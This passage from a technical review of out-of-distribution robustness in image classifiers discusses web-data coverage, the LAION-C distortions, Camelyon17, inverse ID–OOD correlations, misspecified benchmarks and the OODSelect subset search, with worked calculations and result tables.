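Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models like CLIP do well on drawings largely because they were trained on many drawings, and that without them the models are about as robust as those trained on ImageNet.

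On the shifted photographs in ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, the model trained only on photographs had about as much effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION images. Drawings in the training data therefore cannot explain why web-trained models do better with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds. Greater variety among the photographs is a plausible explanation, but the training data may again resemble the test images, because photographs from the web may include many unusual viewpoints too. Nobody has yet removed those photographs from the training data as was done with drawings.

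Training on more photographs helped somewhat, in that a model then needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But adding a small number of renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Artificial corruptions raise the same problem. When Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, its noise, blur and JPEG artefacts differed from the clean ImageNet training images. The web is full of blurred and badly compressed pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a model has seen such pictures before. Li, Klein and colleagues therefore designed a test with stranger distortions (*LAION-C*, 2025).

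They applied six distortions, at five levels of strength, to ImageNet validation images from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of a similar colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Luminance Checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
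- Geometric Shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

They offer three pieces of evidence that LAION contains no such images, but do not prove it. ImageNet-C's corruptions are easy to find in LAION, models do much worse on the new distortions, and by a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION is about 70 from LAION-C, compared with 40 from ImageNet-C.

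For comparison, 19 students looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" row combines the top scores of different people. All the models in the table were trained on ImageNet except GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are general-purpose models from 2024. Values are percentages rounded to whole numbers, and guessing would give about 6%.

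| | ImageNet | LAION-C average | Mosaic | Vertical Lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 90 | 68 | 49 | 54 | 71 | 97 | 81 | 53 |
| EVA02-L | 90 | 67 | 54 | 58 | 78 | 94 | 76 | 41 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 88 | 58 | 53 | 50 | 68 | 99 | 55 | 22 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86 | 47 | 46 | 43 | 62 | 71 | 42 | 18 |
| ViT-B/32, pretrained on LAION | 85 | 36 | 37 | 35 | 36 | 54 | 38 | 19 |
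| ResNet-50 | 81 | 20 | 28 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | | 54 | 43 | 45 | 65 | 80 | 54 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | 50 | 35 | 37 | 46 | 84 | 61 | 38 |
| Best human | | 55 | 58 | 55 | 79 | 63 | 40 | 36 |
| Average human | | 47 | 51 | 44 | 71 | 53 | 34 | 29 |

The best models beat the best humans on average, but mainly on the last three distortions; the two were close on the first three. If the distortions are new to the models, this is evidence that the models generalise. Li and colleagues note, however, that some models could classify pictures in which the stickers hid nearly all of the object, probably by using the visible background. Relying on the background helps in this test but would reduce accuracy where the background is misleading.

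In the table, the ViT-B/16 and the ViT-B/32 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy (85.5% and 85.4%), but the one pretrained on LAION scores 11 points lower on LAION-C. Training data may not be the only cause, because the two networks also divide images into patches of different sizes. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that web-scale pretraining helps with every kind of shift, including those that are rare on the web.

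Training on a distortion, by contrast, greatly improves accuracy on it. Li and colleagues gave one large model extra training on images with the same six distortions, and its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51% to 94%. High scores on ImageNet-C could also come from training on similar distortions.

### New styles or familiar ones

The disagreement is thus about whether web-trained models can handle kinds of image that are absent from their training data, or whether that data already covers most kinds. An early result from Radford and colleagues supports the second explanation. Zero-shot CLIP classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, fewer than a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels, and the team found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data.

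Removing all renditions from LAION does not show whether a model must train on a particular style to recognise it, because this removes every other non-photographic style along with those in the test sets. A model that has never seen a sketch might still recognise one if it has learned from paintings, clip art and cartoons that a dog can look very different from its photograph. Testing this requires removing a single style and keeping the others.

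Kempf and colleagues did so on a small scale. They combined a base set of mostly photographs with five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and Quickdraw, a collection of very simple doodles. They kept the training sets comparable in size and tested the models on classes of sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
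| Photographs and all five styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on the other styles gave about 43% of the improvement that came from training on all styles, including sketches, so there was real but limited generalisation to a new style. Generalisation to Quickdraw failed, even with all the other styles in the training data.

Training on sketches of only some classes could slightly lower accuracy on the others. When Kempf and colleagues added training sketches of other classes that were also possible answers, accuracy on the tested classes fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. When the added sketches showed classes that were not possible answers, it rose to 36.9%. The first model had probably learned that a sketch always shows one of the classes that appeared as sketches in its training data.

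A decisive experiment would repeat this comparison with hundreds of millions of web images, using three training sets of equal size: one without any renditions, one without sketches but with other renditions, and one with everything. If the model trained without sketches classified them almost as well as the model trained on everything, models would be learning to handle new styles from varied training data. If it scored about the same as the model trained without renditions, their robustness would come mostly from having seen the test styles in training. Filtering the images would be hard, because the researchers would first have to decide what counts as a sketch, including whether a photograph of a tattoo does. Even then, a filter that missed 2% of unwanted images would leave in 2 million of every 100 million.

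## The view that the correlation hides failures

The first two views rest on plots of average accuracy, mostly for models trained in ordinary ways. A third view is that the rising lines in these plots depend partly on which models, test sets and averages the researchers examined. Among other models, on other test sets or within one group of images, higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can go together with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

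### Tumour slides from a new hospital

Their best-known example is Camelyon17, the tissue dataset from the first section. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) describes it as 450,000 small patches cut from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. A classifier has to decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. In the usual set-up, it trains on patches from three of the hospitals. The OOD test set is 85,054 patches from the hospital whose patches looked most distinctive.

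Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) lists traces of staining and sample collection as possible spurious features in this dataset. For instance, a classifier might rely on the exact shade of tumour cells at the training hospitals, and then miss the same cells where the stain is paler.

Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so it is not just luck in single runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it, which fits the idea that many of the models depend on visual details that augmentation changes.

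The test set may also contribute to the spread in accuracy. If the 85,054 patches were independent, a measured accuracy of 80% would be uncertain by only 0.3 points. But they come from ten slides, and patches from one slide look alike. If a classifier tends to get a whole slide right or wrong, the test amounts to far fewer independent trials. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a dataset with altered copies of a few images. Having fewer distinct test images increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than having fewer distinct training images. Some of the spread on Camelyon17 could therefore come from the small number of slides, whatever features the models use.

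Some models do well at a new hospital. Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models on Camelyon17, and all of them exceeded 90% OOD accuracy, with larger models generally doing better. Whether this dataset shows a failure to generalise therefore depends on which models one tests.

### Retraining the last layer of ten DenseNets

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used Camelyon17 to look for models that gain ID accuracy and lose OOD accuracy. They started from ten copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, which *WILDS* had trained on the dataset with different random seeds. The network's last layer is a linear classifier that turns a list of features h into a score for each class. Teney and colleagues froze everything else and retrained this layer from ten random starting points, for one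 to ten epochs (passes through the training images). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers.

For any one DenseNet, the starting point made little difference, but training for more epochs tended to raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The decline appeared in nearly all ten networks, but it was small. The enlarged plots that show it cover only two or three percentage points on each axis.

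To cover a wider range, they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushes the classifiers in a group to use different features. For classifiers g₁ to g₂₄, the penalty is

Σ over training images Σ over pairs i < j of ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h).

Here ∇gᵢ(h) lists how much classifier i's highest class score would change with each feature. With two features, two classifiers that both rely on the first each have gradient (1, 0), and the dot product is 1. If one of them relies on the second feature instead, its gradient is (0, 1) and the dot product is 0. Training minimises the usual classification loss plus ten times the penalty, so the classifiers have to label the training images correctly in different ways.

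The resulting 24,000 classifiers had ID accuracies from about 70% to nearly 100%. In the clearest plots, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and then falls, so the best classifiers at the old hospitals are not the best at the new one. The plots for other DenseNets are harder to read because, even with the penalty, large regions of them contain no classifiers.

Engineers don't normally train classifiers with this penalty, so the experiment shows that an ordinary network's features allow a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, but not that engineers often face a large one. The dataset alone doesn't determine the trade-off either. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods on Camelyon17, which build in knowledge about the task, beat all of their classifiers on both kinds of accuracy.

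### How pooling models hides a decline

If the decline occurs with ordinary training, earlier studies should have seen it. Teney and colleagues blame the way those studies sampled and plotted their models. An invented example with two DenseNets illustrates the problem:

| Network | Epochs | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 96.5% | 72% |
| A | 10 | 97.5% | 70% |
| B | 1 | 96.7% | 82% |
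| B | 10 | 97.7% | 80% |

Each network loses 2 points of OOD accuracy while it gains 1 point of ID accuracy. Yet the correlation over all four rows is exactly zero, because the networks differ by 10 points of OOD accuracy for reasons unrelated to the number of epochs. Someone who trains every network for ten epochs sees only the second and fourth rows, which lie almost directly above one another in a plot, and so cannot see the decline.

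The real networks differ even more. For some of the ten DenseNets, OOD accuracies range from about 45% to 70%, and for another from 65% to 90%. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten together, keeping only the classifiers given ordinary training for ten epochs, the points formed a nearly vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues had found the same pattern on some datasets in a survey of 172 dataset pairs, but reported no case of a trade-off.

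Testing many architectures does not solve the problem, because different architectures often make similar mistakes. Tuning every model for ID accuracy makes the problem worse. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark of misleading backgrounds whose creators tuned all methods until they reached 98% to 99% ID accuracy, then reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. That range was too narrow to show a trend in either direction.

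### Five more datasets

Reviewers objected that a single dataset could be an isolated case, so Teney and colleagues added five more. According to the supplement to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, they picked these from the literature without knowing what pattern each would show. They used ordinary training and some common alternatives, such as rebalancing the classes, without the diversity penalty. They repeated each run with ten seeds and measured accuracy after every epoch.

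| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Classify birds into two types, on two types of background | Inverse |
| Yearbook | Classify portraits from other periods as male or female | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
| Research abstracts | Assign papers from another period to one of 172 categories | Inverse |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Inverse with fine-tuning, hardly any trade-off with linear probes |
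| Hospital records | Predict whether a patient will soon return | Mostly positive |

Teney and colleagues count inverse patterns on four of the five datasets, all except the hospital records. They argue that Yearbook belongs in the count, although most of its trend is positive, because the trade-off appears at the high accuracies where the best models are compared.

Only Waterbirds and Yearbook consist of images, and Waterbirds is artificial. In its training images the background mostly matches the type of bird, whereas in the test images each type appears equally often on both backgrounds. Its OOD score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, rather than an average. Waterbirds shows the stronger inverse pattern of the two, but it was designed to penalise reliance on the background. The pattern is weaker in Yearbook, where the shift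 is just the passing of time.

Another reviewer objected that Miller and colleagues had never claimed that the correlation holds everywhere. Teney and colleagues agree, but reply that later researchers took it for granted on new datasets and discarded models with lower ID accuracy, so they could not find out that the assumption was wrong. A few counterexamples are enough to show that the assumption can fail, but not how often it does, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate.

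### When a test set can reveal a spurious feature

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, examine the test sets rather than the models. A spurious feature lowers OOD accuracy only if it is misleading in the OOD images. If cows stand on grass in both the training and the test images, a classifier that uses grass to identify cows will do well on both, and the test will not detect its reliance on grass.

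Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) explains why this matters with a medical example. In one collection of lung images, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube can score well on these images, and also at a second hospital if its patients have tubes. But it will miss untreated patients, for whom the diagnosis matters most.

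To state the condition, let f_all be a classifier that uses every correlation in the training data, and f_stable one that uses only features whose relation to the label stays the same. A test set is well specified, meaning suitable for detecting reliance on spurious features, if

OOD accuracy of f_stable > OOD accuracy of f_all,

and misspecified if using every correlation still works well. The theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal the reliance, and adds that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. An earlier version, in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), puts the condition in words: the shift must either reverse the spurious correlation or make it sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

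A small calculation shows what "sufficiently" means. Let the label y be +1 or −1. A stable feature r equals μy plus standard normal noise everywhere. A spurious feature s equals νy plus independent standard normal noise in the training source, and ν′y plus such noise in the test source. A classifier predicts the sign of r + ws, where w ≥ 0 is its reliance on the spurious feature. Its accuracies are

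ID accuracy = Φ((μ + wν)/√(1 + w²)) and OOD accuracy = Φ((μ + wν′)/√(1 + w²)),

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. A classifier with w = 0 scores Φ(μ) in both places. Relying on s therefore lowers OOD accuracy exactly when

(μ + wν′)/√(1 + w²) < μ.

The table uses μ = ν = 1.

| Reliance w | ID accuracy | OOD, s half as strong (ν′ = 0.5) | OOD, s uninformative (ν′ = 0) | OOD, s reversed (ν′ = −1) |
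|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 87% | 81% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 86% | 76% | 50% |

The model with the highest ID accuracy has the lowest OOD accuracy if the shift reverses the spurious feature or makes it uninformative. But if the shift only halves the feature's strength, the classifier that ignores the feature has the lowest accuracy on both test sets, so a benchmark with this shift would reward the reliance it is supposed to detect. For w = 1, the turning point is ν′ = 0.41. The half-strength column also contains a slight version of the Camelyon17 curve, with OOD accuracy rising from 84% to 87% and then falling to 86%.

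*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports results for three groups of coloured handwritten digits. Colour mostly agrees with the label in two groups and mostly contradicts it in the third. Standard methods had high accuracy on the first two groups and low accuracy on the third. When the researchers added another group with contradicting colours, the worst accuracy came much closer to the typical accuracy. A test group with a reversed cue is therefore hard only if the training data lacks the reversal.

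### What the audit of benchmarks implies

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then checked the datasets in *WILDS* and in DomainBed, a suite that includes PACS and other image collections with several styles or sources. Most showed accuracy on the line, and so count as misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious features. They recommend that researchers prefer benchmarks without the line, and suggest looking for events that changed the data naturally, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI adds a warning against averaging results across datasets, since one well-specified dataset can disappear among several others. (Teney and colleagues use the word "misspecification" almost the other way round, for tasks where ordinary training does raise ID accuracy at the expense of OOD accuracy.)

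The audit could help explain the earlier finding that special training algorithms add only 1 or 2 points on collections such as PACS. If spurious features remain useful after a shift, training a model to ignore them will improve its accuracy little. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tested one such algorithm, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), on text. IRM looks for a classifier that works in several training environments at once. In nine experiments its ID accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than that of ordinary training. When the researchers inverted the spurious cue in the test data, IRM was more accurate in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Because the experiments used text and deliberate inversions, the size of these gains does not carry over to natural shifts in images. But the results confirm that the choice of test set can determine which method looks better.

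Whether a benchmark is misspecified depends on its purpose. For example, people who use a classifier on satellite images like those in *WILDS* do face the shift to later years. If a cue still works on later images, relying on it does not harm those users, and they can use the straight line to predict that a classifier with higher in-distribution accuracy will also do better on those images. The theorem is no reason to distrust the line on that shift, but it is a reason not to infer that the classifier has learned the right features or will cope with a different shift.

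If the recommended benchmarks include only test sets on which ID accuracy fails to predict OOD accuracy, researchers cannot use them to estimate how often it fails in general.

### An average that rises while one group falls

Even when accuracy on an OOD test set clearly rises with in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on some of its images may fall. Suppose that the cues learned in training still work on 70% of the OOD images (group A) but mislead the classifier on the other 30% (group B).

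| Model | ID accuracy | Group A (70%) | Group B (30%) | All OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 40% | 68% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 30% | 72% |

The average for model 3 is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72. In the last column, OOD accuracy rises with each gain in ID accuracy. But the model with the highest accuracy on group B has the lowest accuracy in every other column.

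From model 1 to model 3, accuracy rises by 30 points on A and falls by 20 on B, so model 3 has the higher average as long as B makes up less than 60% of the images. At a hospital or camera site where B made up 70%, models 1, 2 and 3 would average 53%, 52% and 48%, which would reverse the ranking without any change in the models or in either group.

The groups are known in this example, but in most real test sets nobody has labelled them, so it is hard to find out whether they exist.

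### Searching for the images on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a search method called OODSelect in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. The only information it needs about the images is which models classify them correctly.

1. Train many models on the same training images. Depending on the dataset, there were between 710 and 4,200, with designs from AlexNet to vision transformers.
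2. Measure each model's ID accuracy, and record for every OOD image which models get it right.
3. Choose a subset size S and give each OOD image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1. Then adjust the weights gradually so as to minimise

   correlation(ID accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²,

   with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term, whose importance λ sets, keeps the total weight close to S.
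4. Use 60% of the models for this search and another 20% to choose among the resulting subsets. Measure the final correlation on the remaining 20%.
5. Repeat with other sizes, and look for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

The table gives the results for these largest subsets. A few extreme models can dominate the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but not the rank correlation.

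| OOD test set | Images or texts | Correlation on all | Largest subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (text) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs from LabelMe | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
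| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-rays are the clearest case. The models were trained on four collections to distinguish X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without, and the OOD images came from a fifth. Salaudeen and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.60 for the 55,000 images, compared with 0.86 for the full set, in a plot that does not quite agree with their list of results. The discrepancy matters little, because with 50,000 images, still 70% of the total, the correlation is −0.83 and the rank correlation is −0.87.

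On Terra Incognita, a subset of 1,000 images has a correlation of −0.77. In the examples shown, the excluded images show bobcats in daylight at the centre of the frame, much like the training images. The selected images include half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots. But the rank correlation for this subset is only −0.22, so the order of the models is not clearly reversed.

On PACS and at hospital 5, the ordinary correlation is negative but the rank correlation is positive. Most of the order among the models is therefore not reversed, and the negative correlation must come largely from a minority of models with unusual accuracies. Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions do not change when they use ranks, which is true for the chest X-rays and CivilComments but not for these two subsets.

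The Camelyon17 rows also appear to contradict the finding that ID accuracy predicts almost nothing on this dataset. But judging by the patch counts, neither hospital is the usual test hospital, whose 85,054 patches look distinctive, and the models are different too. The same dataset can show a tight line, a wide vertical spread or a decline, depending on the hospital and the models.

OODSelect looks for the largest subset on which better models score lower overall, so it will include many images on which better models do not do worse. A subset covering 77% of the X-rays therefore does not mean that better models do worse on 77% of them. In the example with groups A and B, better models do worse only on B, which makes up 30% of the images. Adding a seventh of group A to B gives a subset covering 40% of all images, and the models still score 52.5%, 50% and 45% on it. In the X-ray experiment,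 the correlation is −0.99 for 30,000 images and weakens as the subset grows, reaching about zero at 60,000.

A strong negative correlation can also reflect a very small loss in accuracy. If three models with ID accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% score 50.2%, 50.1% and 50.0% on a subset, the correlation is about −1, but the model with the highest ID accuracy scores only 0.2 percentage points below the one with the lowest.

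### Whether subsets chosen afterwards are evidence

One objection is that anyone who searches through thousands of images for a negative correlation will find one. If models made their mistakes at random, the weaker models would still happen to get some images right that the stronger ones got wrong.

Testing held-out models answers this version of the objection, because a coincidence among the models used for the search would not recur in models that played no part in it. Random subsets of at least 5,000 X-rays had correlations between 0.84 and 0.86, almost the same as the full set, so taking a subset does not in itself reverse the trend.

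However, the held-out models are not fully independent of those used in the search, because different models tend to get the same images wrong, as Mania and colleagues found on ImageNet. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the search with separate families of networks, so that ResNets, for example, appeared in either the search or the final measurement but not both. The negative correlation on the X-rays weakened but did not disappear, which suggests that part of the pattern is specific to a family and part is common to all.

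Salaudeen and colleagues tested whether OODSelect merely collects difficult images by also selecting the images that the most models got wrong. Small subsets of these images have a correlation of zero, because no model gets any of them right. With 25,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.08 for this selection and −0.98 for OODSelect, so difficulty alone does not explain the X-ray result. The evidence is less clear for hospital 5, where the 2,500 most misclassified patches had a rank correlation of −0.74 and the OODSelect subset of the same size had one of 0.26.

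Wrong labels can also reverse a correlation, since a better model will disagree with them more often, but a test of zero-shot vision-language models by Salaudeen and colleagues counts against this as the main cause. These models' accuracy on the selected images correlated positively with their accuracy on the ID images in every image dataset, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If most of the selected labels were wrong, the better zero-shot models should have done worse on the selected images too. The reversal seems to come from what models learn from the particular training images. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that zero-shot models are immune to spurious features, because both sets of images may be OOD for these models, or both may have been in their training data.

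The controls provide less evidence about what the selected images have in common. They all use the same pool of OOD images. Nobody has used the selected X-rays to predict which X-rays in a new collection would show the reversal, which would be the best evidence that they form a real group. There is some evidence that they do, since subsets of different sizes overlap more than expected by chance, and the selected patients differ from the rest in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. A label for certain conditions of the lining of the lungs applies to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. These differences are statistically significant, but they do not identify the feature that misleads the models.

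The photographs have no such patient information, so Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe what distinguishes the selected images. The answers for VLCS, a collection of everyday scenes, included "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers concede that this approach gives inconsistent results, and add that some spurious features may be impossible to put into words.

In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of mixing different kinds of OOD image, but they softened this to "can be" in the abstract published at the NeurIPS conference. The more cautious wording fits the results better, because the subsets range in size from 6% to 77% and two of the seven reversals depend on the type of correlation.

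The datasets did not include ImageNet, so it is unknown whether ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet contains a large group of images on which better models do worse. Teney and colleagues cite the nearest evidence, a CIFAR-10 test set called CIFAR-10-Neg that Kaplun and colleagues assembled, on which image classifiers become less accurate as their ID accuracy rises. A linear fit with an R² of 0.99 therefore does not rule out such a group, but it limits how much the group can affect the average.

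## Why the accuracies of different models fall on a line

A line fitted to hundreds of existing models helps to predict a new model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy only if the cause of the line also applies to the new model. Researchers have proposed three causes. Some images may be harder than others for every model. The distribution shift may change the images in a way unrelated to how the models work. Or nearly all the models may make the same mistakes.

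### Images that are harder for every model

Recht and colleagues derive a line from a simple model of image difficulty, which they offer as an illustration rather than the true explanation. In the model, every image has a difficulty τ and every classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), which is 50% when skill equals difficulty. Within a test set, difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ².

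Φ(s − τ) is the probability that a standard normal number ε falls below s − τ. The classifier is therefore right whenever τ + ε is below s. Since τ + ε is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1,

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

On the probit scale, accuracy is simply (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of skill. For two test sets with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², eliminating s gives

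probit accuracy on set 2 = u × probit accuracy on set 1 + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). Neither number depends on the classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line.

If the variance is 1 in both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, then u = 1 and v = −0.5/√2 ≈ −0.35.

| Skill | In-distribution (ID) accuracy | Probit before | Probit after | OOD accuracy | Drop in points |
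|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.35 | 36% | 14 |
| 1.19 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.49 | 69% | 11 |
| 2.33 | 95% | 1.64 | 1.29 | 90% | 5 |

The drop in accuracy shrinks as skill grows, even though the new images are harder on average by the same amount for every classifier. The real ImageNet line has a probit slope of 0.94 instead of 1, which in this model means that difficulty varies more among the new images. If difficulty has mean 0 and variance 1 among the old images, the line corresponds to a mean of 0.46 and a variance of 1.26 among the new ones.

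Such a fit is weak evidence, because suitable means and variances can produce any rising line. The fit is also not specific to the normal distribution, since Andreassen and colleagues found nearly the same R² for ImageNet-V2 on the probit scale (0.995) as on the logit scale (0.996).

Measuring difficulty and checking whether it predicts the drop is more informative. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) had suggested that the original CIFAR-10 test set and the rebuilt one, CIFAR-10.1, might mix easy and hard images in different proportions. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) tested a finer version of this idea in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*. They trained several ResNets on CIFAR-10 and, for each image, averaged the class probabilities across the networks. The entropy of this average is 0 if the networks are certain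 and agree, and 2.3 if the average gives all ten classes equal probability. An image's "confusion score" is this entropy averaged over the course of training. The mean score was 0.36 for the CIFAR-10 test images, 0.55 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.64 for CINIC-10.

Şimşek and colleagues then divided the images into 40 groups by score, measured a network's accuracy on each group of CIFAR-10 images, and reweighted the groups to match the other test set. For example, a network with 90% accuracy on low-confusion images and 50% on high-confusion ones would have a predicted accuracy of 82% on a test set with 20% high-confusion images, and 74% on one with 40%. For about 400 networks of three types, the predictions formed a straight line. They were close to the real accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 and furthest off on CINIC-10, where Şimşek and colleagues attribute the error to wrong labels.

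These results support the idea that a shift can lower accuracy by changing the mix of easy and hard images. But the scores come from networks trained on CIFAR-10, so they do not measure how hard an image is for classifiers in general. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on CIFAR-10. These networks formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. If the images in CIFAR-10.2 were harder by a fixed amount for every classifier, there would be only one line, so part of their extra difficulty seems to exist only for models trained on CIFAR-10.

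### A shift in a direction unrelated to the models

Miller and colleagues also prove a theorem that produces a line without assigning difficulties to images. It concerns two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and treats an image as a list x of d numbers. In the training source, x is normally distributed around my, where m is a fixed vector, with variance σ² in every direction. The shift replaces m and σ by

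m′ = αm + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α, β and γ are positive numbers, and Δ is a random vector of length 1. The shift can weaken the original signal, change the amount of noise, and add a new difference between the classes in the direction of Δ.

A linear classifier multiplies x by a list of weights θ and answers with the sign of the result. Only the direction of θ matters, so we can give it length 1. The classifier's probit accuracy is then θ·m/σ in the training source, and after the shift it is

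θ·m′/σ′ = (α/γ) × (θ·m/σ) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ.

The first term is the old probit accuracy multiplied by α/γ, which is the slope of the line for every classifier. The other term is the classifier's distance from the line. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so θ·Δ is typically only about 1/√d. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

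|new probit accuracy − (α/γ) × old probit accuracy| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 log(2/δ)/d).

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. With β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.025 on the probit scale, which is at most 1 percentage point of accuracy. If each image had only 10 numbers, the bound would be 0.43, or at most 17 percentage points.

This argument requires the classifier to be independent of the shift. If an adversary who knows θ points Δ in the opposite direction, then θ·Δ = −1 and the distance from the line is β/(γσ), however large d is. Training data that contains information about Δ can make θ·Δ positive, which puts the classifier above the line.

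The theorem covers only linear classifiers, although nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line in a simulation. It also assumes that the data varies equally in all directions, but real images vary much more in broad areas of light and dark than from one pixel to the next.

Two equally accurate classifiers can lose different amounts of accuracy under the same noise if their features vary on different scales. Suppose that two features are normally distributed within each class, one with mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the other with mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, where the sign of the mean depends on the class. A classifier that uses either feature alone has an accuracy of Φ(1) = 84%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both features lowers the accuracy to Φ(1/√1.25) = 81% for the first feature and Φ(0.1/√0.26) = 58% for the second. If the noise added to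 each feature instead has half that feature's standard deviation, both accuracies fall to 81%.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. With isotropic noise, which has the same strength in every direction, the linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy had an R² of 0.44. With noise of similar magnitude and the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, the R² was 0.93. Both tests used the same classifiers and underlying images, so this is good evidence that the structure of the noise affects how well the line fits. But 0.93 is well below the 0.99 or more found on the rebuilt test sets. The theory also doesn't explain why many corruptions produce a tighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

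### Models that make the same mistakes

Suppose model B correctly classifies every image that model A does. B's lead over A then consists of the images that only B classifies correctly. If a shift makes such images 10% more common for every pair of models, every lead grows by 10%, and the models' accuracies stay on a straight line with a slope of 1.1. Changes in how many images all models get right, or all get wrong, move the line up or down without bending it.

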